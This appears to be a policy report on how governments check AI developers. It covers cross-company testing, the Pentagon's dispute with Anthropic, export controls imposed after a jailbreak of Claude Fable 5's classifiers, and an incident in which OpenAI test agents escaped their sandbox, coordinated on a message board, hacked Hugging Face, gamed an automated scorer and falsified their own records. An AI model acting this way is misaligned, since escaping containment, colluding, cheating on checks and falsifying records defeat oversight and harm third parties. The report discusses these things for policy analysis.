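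The 2025 cross-tests do not settle which description fits better. Anthropic published severe criticism of GPT-4.1, including that it had explained how to weaponise anthrax. It also reported that its own models succeeded at hidden sabotage much more often than OpenAI's, although it attributed most of the difference to its testing software. Both disclosures suggest honest reporting. But the criticism did little harm to either company, since both had newer models by the time the results appeared and could say that these had improved. The companies also exchanged results before publication, to avoid misunderstandings according to Bowman and colleagues, but this would also have given each a chance to ask for gentler wording.

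Competition law limits such cooperation, because the United States and the European Union both prohibit many agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Companies can probably defend a shared scale for jailbreaks fairly easily, because it helps them fix faults and leaves each free to decide what to sell. A joint promise to delay new models until they all pass a test would be riskier, even if the motive were safety, because it would limit what customers can buy. An agreement to shut out a competitor that failed the test could carry a similar risk. METR's procedure is probably less risky than direct exchanges between companies, since each company gives its secrets to METR and receives a private report about itself.

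In practice, a coalition of developers is better able to find faults than to punish them. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders. That applies here too, and a government is the obvious candidate to impose them.

### What a pooled report adds

METR examined four companies together and asked similar questions over the same month, so an official can learn from the report whether a weakness is common to the industry or peculiar to one company. A legislature needs to know this when deciding whether to regulate every developer. Separate reports by different evaluators would be a poor substitute because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, evaluators design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare.

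Pooling should also make omissions easier to spot. If three companies hand over figures on how often their monitoring fails and a fourth does not, the evaluator knows to ask it for them. An evaluator who sees only one company may not realise that such figures exist.

Anonymity could bring out facts that no company would publish under its own name, but it makes those facts less useful. Suppose an official thinks that each of four developers has a 10% chance of having badly inadequate monitoring, then learns from a pooled report that exactly one of them does. If the report doesn't name the developer, the official should now put the chance at 25% for each. The three careful developers look riskier than before, and the careless one still looks much safer than it is. This resembles the "smoke screen" that King and Lenox feared in the chemical industry. Such a report would be of little help to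 an export-control officer or a defence buyer, who has to decide about a particular company.

Other evaluators do compare companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, describes tests that used the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models and none for the two strongest, a difference large enough for a buyer to act on. But the comparison covers only how well safeguards resist attack, which outsiders can test with much less help from the companies than METR needed.

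A regulator could get both kinds of information by asking to read METR's four private reports in confidence. But the companies might tell METR less if they expected a regulator to read the reports.

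## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: a dispute that testing could not settle

The US Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and tested each version of Claude before putting it into service. On 3 March 2026 the department nevertheless formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The contract and the two refusals

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

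The military used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

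Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said that if Amodei refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

On 27 February President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March the department completed the paperwork for two designations, each under a different statute. Six days later Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the appeals court in Washington.

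### Who decides what the military may do with Claude

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. The serious argument behind this is that Congress, the courts and voters can hold the military to account for how it fights, but have no say in a company's terms of service. Those terms also have to be interpreted. It may be unclear, for example, whether a drone that chooses its own target from a list an officer approved is engaged in autonomous warfare, and a commander may not have time to ask the supplier.

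Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, called this a practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues more generally that a military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

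Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

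Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a company that sells to the military can keep conditions on how the military uses the product.

If trials had shown that Claude distinguished soldiers from civilians better than trained people do, Anthropic's objection concerning weapons would have been weaker, though someone would still have had to decide how many errors were acceptable. Good test results would not have answered its objection to surveillance, which might have been stronger if Claude were more capable.

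The department also said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In this case the company, rather than the government, received an assurance that the other side could give whether or not it was true. Anthropic could not check it, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude to do.

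### The fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off

The department did eventually raise factual doubts about Claude. On 24 February, Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify it. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its limits. He also wrote that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors.

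Two Anthropic executives answered in declarations to the California court that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it for the department's systems. The model also did not change on its own, they said. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train a replacement version, and the department and its cloud providers tested each one before approving it.

This was still the company's own account, but it was better evidence than a system card. A witness who lies in a declaration risks a perjury charge, and the department, which controls the use of Claude on its systems, had a strong incentive to point out any mistake. The department offered no evidence against the executives' account.

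The department instead changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only updates. The department later said that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that Anthropic was different because the department could not trust it, partly due to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

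The evidence refuted the department's main factual claim within weeks, but the department did not change its decision. Officials may have been unwilling to back down, but their other actions also suggest that sabotage was not their main worry. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have made the military more dependent on Claude. That threat makes sense if he wanted the model on his own terms. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

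This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency may need a supplier it distrusts, but it is easier to explain if the disagreement was mainly over authority. An inspector can help when an official doubts what a company says about its product, but not when the official believes the company and denies that it should have a say in how the product is used.

### Two statutes and two rulings

The two courts reached opposite results, largely because the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently.

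| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
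| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She held that an "adversary" under the statute is someone who might commit covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become one by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

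Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. The department relied instead on Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. His conflict of interest was much like that of an auditor paid by the polluter, except that the pressure was towards an unfavourable report.

The ruling did not lift the second designation. In early September Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported. The government told the appeals court the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

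The appeals court then upheld the second one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the supplier does not need a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

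Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, the latest status on record as of December 2026. Under the September ruling, the department may continue to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. (The export controls of June 2026 were a separate matter.)

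### What an inspection would have had to show

An inspection could have tested Michael's original fear fairly easily. Inspectors would have had to show that Anthropic had no connection or password that would let it send commands to a deployed model, and that the model in use was the one the department had approved. The department and its contractors could have checked most of this without Anthropic's help. The department said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim in court to have found any.

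The later fear, that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, is much harder to rule out. The department and its cloud providers test new models by giving them prompts that resemble real tasks, then comparing the responses with earlier results and human answers. A model with a hidden trigger could pass such a test, just as the model with a hidden goal got past the auditors who could only ask it questions.

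The department therefore could have made a better technical argument than it did. Lin noted that the department offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate. To check the new model convincingly, inspectors would have needed its weights, its training data and a record of what Anthropic had changed since the previous version. They would also have needed to look for triggers related to the two prohibited uses. Finding no sign of tampering would have made tampering seem less likely but would not have ruled it out.

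During oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might be unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those are reasons to test any company's AI model carefully before using it in a war, but they don't explain why the department should exclude Anthropic in particular.

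Inspectors could also have established which military tasks Claude refuses to perform. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the military was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. The appeals court instead relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because a model may refuse some requests even if its developer cannot see or control how people use it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

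A reliable list of Claude Gov's refusals would have helped commanders avoid surprises, but it might not have helped Anthropic in court. Any refusals of tasks the department wanted done would have confirmed what the majority called manipulation, even if Anthropic had been honest about them. If the list had been empty, the department would still have objected to the limits in the contract.

Only an agreement between the two sides, or a decision by somebody with authority over both, could settle who sets those limits. Congress could, for example, ban the two uses or forbid suppliers to restrict lawful ones. If the limits survived in some form, inspectors could check whether the military was complying with them. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. A congressional committee or the department's inspector general could use those scores to look for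 possible prohibited use without giving Anthropic a say in any operation.

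## The export controls on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it, over whether outsiders could get past the model's safeguards. Testers can investigate that question, whereas the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about who sets the limits on military use. Commerce imposed the controls even though government testers had attacked the safeguards before the release, and withdrew them 18 days later.

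### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the general public and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to check for dangerous requests. If a classifier blocked a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

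The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, and perhaps eventually a universal one.

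Officials also knew the release date. A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government several times and nobody objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

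On Thursday 11 June Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

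The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. It denies that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything.

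Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his order at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to notify a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security notes that Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

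According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. A 2018 statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An existing regulation lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

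The order did not fit either ground well. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement applied to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. It was also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. People who use Fable 5 over the internet send questions and receive answers, but they never receive a copy of the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under export law.

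Commerce could reply that access sometimes amounts to a transfer, because a rival can train its own model on many of another model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible. No court ruled on that authority. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it could use the model again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

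The export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. If a jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a tool for hackers, American criminals could use it as well as foreign ones, and Lutnick's order did not restrict Americans. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, but the executive order of 2 June gave them no power to require this. They may have used export law because it was the closest alternative available.

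### What Amazon's report showed

Officials feared that the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos 5 had failed. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but could not find out what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

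Anthropic's account of the same report is much milder. With the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models and found that several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

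Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the findings could be reproduced with other commercial and open-source models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Anthropic chose Moussouris, and many of the signatories use such models in their work and wanted Fable 5 back.

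The comparison with weaker models addresses only part of the government's concern. It shows that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new, but not that the same method would have failed on harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. In *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, makes the government's case that Fable 5 would also be dangerous if people could easily get past its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release.

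Anthropic says the method did not get that far. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls these over-blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In its view, Amazon's researchers got past the blocks on requests within this margin, but not beyond it. Officials could have checked this by applying the method to tasks that the weaker models fail. CAISI had the access to do so, but any results it had are not public.

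The government's decision to treat Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5 was more consistent than its critics allowed. They asked why Commerce had not restricted GPT-5.5 if that model could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar set by Mythos. Restricting only the stronger model made sense if the government was worried about what else might get through the gap, rather than the particular flaws Amazon's researchers found.

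### The controls come off in two steps

Anthropic's technical staff talked to officials almost every day after the order. On 15 June they met at the Commerce Department, with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, present. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick. According to people familiar with the talks, cited in Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Amodei took a "hands-off role", which helped reduce friction between the two sides.

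On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. The export controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

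Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5 and could end an organisation's access at any time, whereas anybody could open an account for Fable 5. Commerce was relying more on its control over the users than on the model's resistance to attack.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result for an individual attempt, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, somebody who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

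1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The real risk is probably lower. Anthropic says the output that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring may detect someone who keeps trying. The figure also applies to one specific technique, so it is weak evidence about a new one. The fix also made the classifier interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account is the only source for this verdict. Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its assessments, so it could not confirm or correct the account. If Anthropic described the verdict fairly, it helps the company but is awkward for the government, because CAISI also praised the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his order.

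Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments to the US government on the day the controls ended. It said they were partly new and partly continued nearly two years of work with officials.

| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do | What kind of check it is |
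|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let officials test models and their safeguards before broad release, if a model materially advances abilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff working alongside them | Independent evaluation |
| Fast information sharing | Investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell officials, and let them test the new safeguards | The nearest to accepted monitoring |
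| Joint research | Provide dedicated teams, computing power and expertise for the government's testing and research | Help for the government, which does not check Anthropic |
| Common standard | Work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation | A basis for later audits or coalition verification |

Early access comes close to monitoring if Anthropic releases models often, but officials still see only one model at one point in time. Only the promise to share information continues after a release, when users are probing the safeguards. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, so it has plenty of information to share.

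Even this is a weak form of monitoring, because officials learn only what Anthropic tells them, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant". Officials would see far more if they could read the incident logs themselves or send someone to read them.

Lutnick described the company's obligations differently. Frenkel and Swanson, who reported on his letter of 30 June for the *New York Times*, list three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

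- detect and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

The last of these sounds broader than Anthropic's own promise, since it has no threshold of significance. Lutnick also reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed. A developer can usually withdraw from monitoring it has accepted, but Anthropic would risk a new licence requirement if it did.

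### What ended the controls

Lutnick says the controls ended because Anthropic dealt with the problem. In his letter of 26 June he cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government, and in his letter of 30 June he credited the company with steps to address the risks. Sacks had stated the condition the day after the order, when he said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic trained a classifier that seems to meet that condition, and the controls ended.

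Evidence that the danger had always been small seems to have mattered less. Anthropic made that argument on 12 June, saying that other public models could find the same flaws, but the controls remained. Officials may have needed two weeks to check the claim, but Lutnick did not mention it in his letters, as reported. He described risks that Anthropic had addressed, so he never conceded that the order was a mistake.

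The new classifier and the commitments arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. The commitments probably mattered for the Mythos 5 clearance in particular, because the classifier was built for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

Another explanation does not require officials to have changed their minds about Anthropic at all. On the day of the order, an administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. The controls ended within three weeks. If the government was only buying time, it might have lifted them on roughly the same date whatever Anthropic promised. (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the official's remark.)

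Both sides were under heavy pressure to settle. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, and its best products were switched off, so it had a strong reason to make commitments quickly, including ones it might otherwise have resisted. The government risked damaging confidence in the American AI industry, and some European politicians were already calling the shutdown a reason to stop depending on that industry. The open letter, the lawsuit and questions from Congress added to the pressure. None of this appears in the reported passages of Lutnick's letters, but an official who gave way to lobbying would be unlikely to put that in writing.

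Personal relations may also have mattered. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" and said its conduct had created a lack of trust. The two sides even disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach that Friday. Lutnick addressed the first letter to Amodei and the second to Brown. If changing negotiators helped, as Wingrove and Metz's sources believe, then some of the distrust was about how the company behaved on the phone, which no test of the model would have removed.

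Anthropic and the government most likely struck a bargain, then, in which Anthropic supplied a fix and some promises, and both sides had reasons to agree quickly. The episode is only moderate evidence that technical findings can restore a government's trust, and much stronger evidence that officials wanted to see the company respond.

### What Congress could not find out

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the kind of information that would settle these questions. Their letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), contained 12 questions. The members asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, who had taken part in them, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had judged every model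 by the same standard. They also asked what criteria Lutnick would use to lift the requirement. They requested an answer by 26 June, the day of the partial clearance.

Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June, as reported, do not give those criteria. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

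When members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. He did not say that CAISI had recommended the controls, and Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI played only a minor part. Lutnick issued the order less than a day after Amazon's calls on Thursday night. That was enough time to read a report and repeat some of its tests, but hardly enough to compare Fable 5 with its rivals across many tasks, unless CAISI had done that work before the release.

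Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, and said the law did not require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. A review might have slowed the government down in a real emergency, but it would also have given someone outside Commerce a chance to ask whether weaker models could do the same thing.

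Without an agreed standard, it is difficult to rule out hostility towards Anthropic as a motive for the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether the real motive was national security. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any link to the defence dispute, and the calls from six companies show that officials had some outside reason to act. But if officials already distrusted Anthropic, they would have interpreted Amazon's report in the least favourable way.

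### Why testing before release did not prevent the order

Even extensive testing by skilled people can miss things. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a model without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries occur at a steady average rate, the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 outsiders then spend an hour each trying, they could still be expected to find as many as ten. A release to hundreds of millions of people is therefore a much bigger test than any done before release.

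The testers in this case did not really fail. They had reported no universal jailbreak, and the jailbreak that alarmed the government was, at least by Anthropic's account, a narrow one of the sort the company had predicted. The larger problem was that nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to such a jailbreak. Developers and officials had no shared scale for its severity, and the agencies working on a threshold under the June order had until August to produce it. An official who heard about the jailbreak from six companies in one night could see it as an emergency, even though Anthropic regarded it as routine.

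A good test result also did not bind the government. The testers could advise, but Lutnick could act without them, and he did not have to explain why he gave their findings less weight than Amazon's. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about future models. A company that spends weeks helping officials test a model will expect the result to influence their later decisions.

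Kessler offered the opposite incentive when he told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June order. This may well persuade them to take part. But Anthropic says it had already let the government test Fable 5 when Commerce restricted the model, and Kessler's warning does not specify what protection companies get by taking part.

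Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would "have never happened" if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the fault. If so, more testing before the release would have helped less than an agreed procedure for after it, setting out who can ask for a pause, what evidence they must show, and how long the pause lasts. Anthropic's commitments supply part of such a procedure. The company also said it was setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and would start responding to the most severe ones as soon as it confirmed them. But none of the four commitments requires Anthropic to withdraw a model when officials ask, which is what the two sides had argued about on 12 June.

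### Whether Anthropic has kept its commitments

The work on a common standard is the easiest for the public to check, because Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks and the Frontier Model Forum's similar framework are both public. But both cover only jailbreaks used for cyberattacks, while the commitment was to a standard for security and evaluation in general.

The White House reportedly asked Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, which suggests that the US government was getting those models before release. The request does not show how long officials had the models or whether they could also test the safeguards.

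Neither side has published enough to judge the promises on information sharing and joint research. Commerce does not appear to have used its right to reconsider, which is mildly reassuring. But an official who receives no jailbreak reports cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is withholding them or has nothing to report. Anthropic could help by publishing how many jailbreaks it confirmed, how many it reported, and how quickly it reported them, without describing any of them. CAISI could then compare those figures with its own records and with reports that researchers send directly to the government.

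## OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face attack

Anthropic's promise to tell officials about jailbreaks is useful only if the company is willing to report bad news about itself. OpenAI published a lot of such news in the summer of 2026, and California sued OpenAI that November.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment, found one another on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, and no human had told them to.

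### What OpenAI admitted

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and announced its involvement the next day.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. A week later, it added that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used publicly exposed login details on other services.

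The full accounts followed on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages. A separate analysis, which METR and Redwood Research wrote at OpenAI's request, ran to 91. In a summary of its own findings, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company made several embarrassing admissions:

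- In late May an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests.
- OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
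- OpenAI had left out the protections it gives its customers. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused mainly on the missed signs. An official who read the admissions would have reason to think OpenAI more candid than before but less careful. The passages that would most help another developer avoid the same mistake would also most help a lawyer show that OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

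### Six days inside OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the outside investigation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought the total to six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

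Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the cheating answers would have passed.

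This improved on the first public account, in which OpenAI said its models had been trying to obtain the test solutions. The difference matters for safety because the agents were trying to deceive whoever checked their work. They also researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigators had good access to those records. OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chain of thought, and time with nine of its researchers. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, it supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

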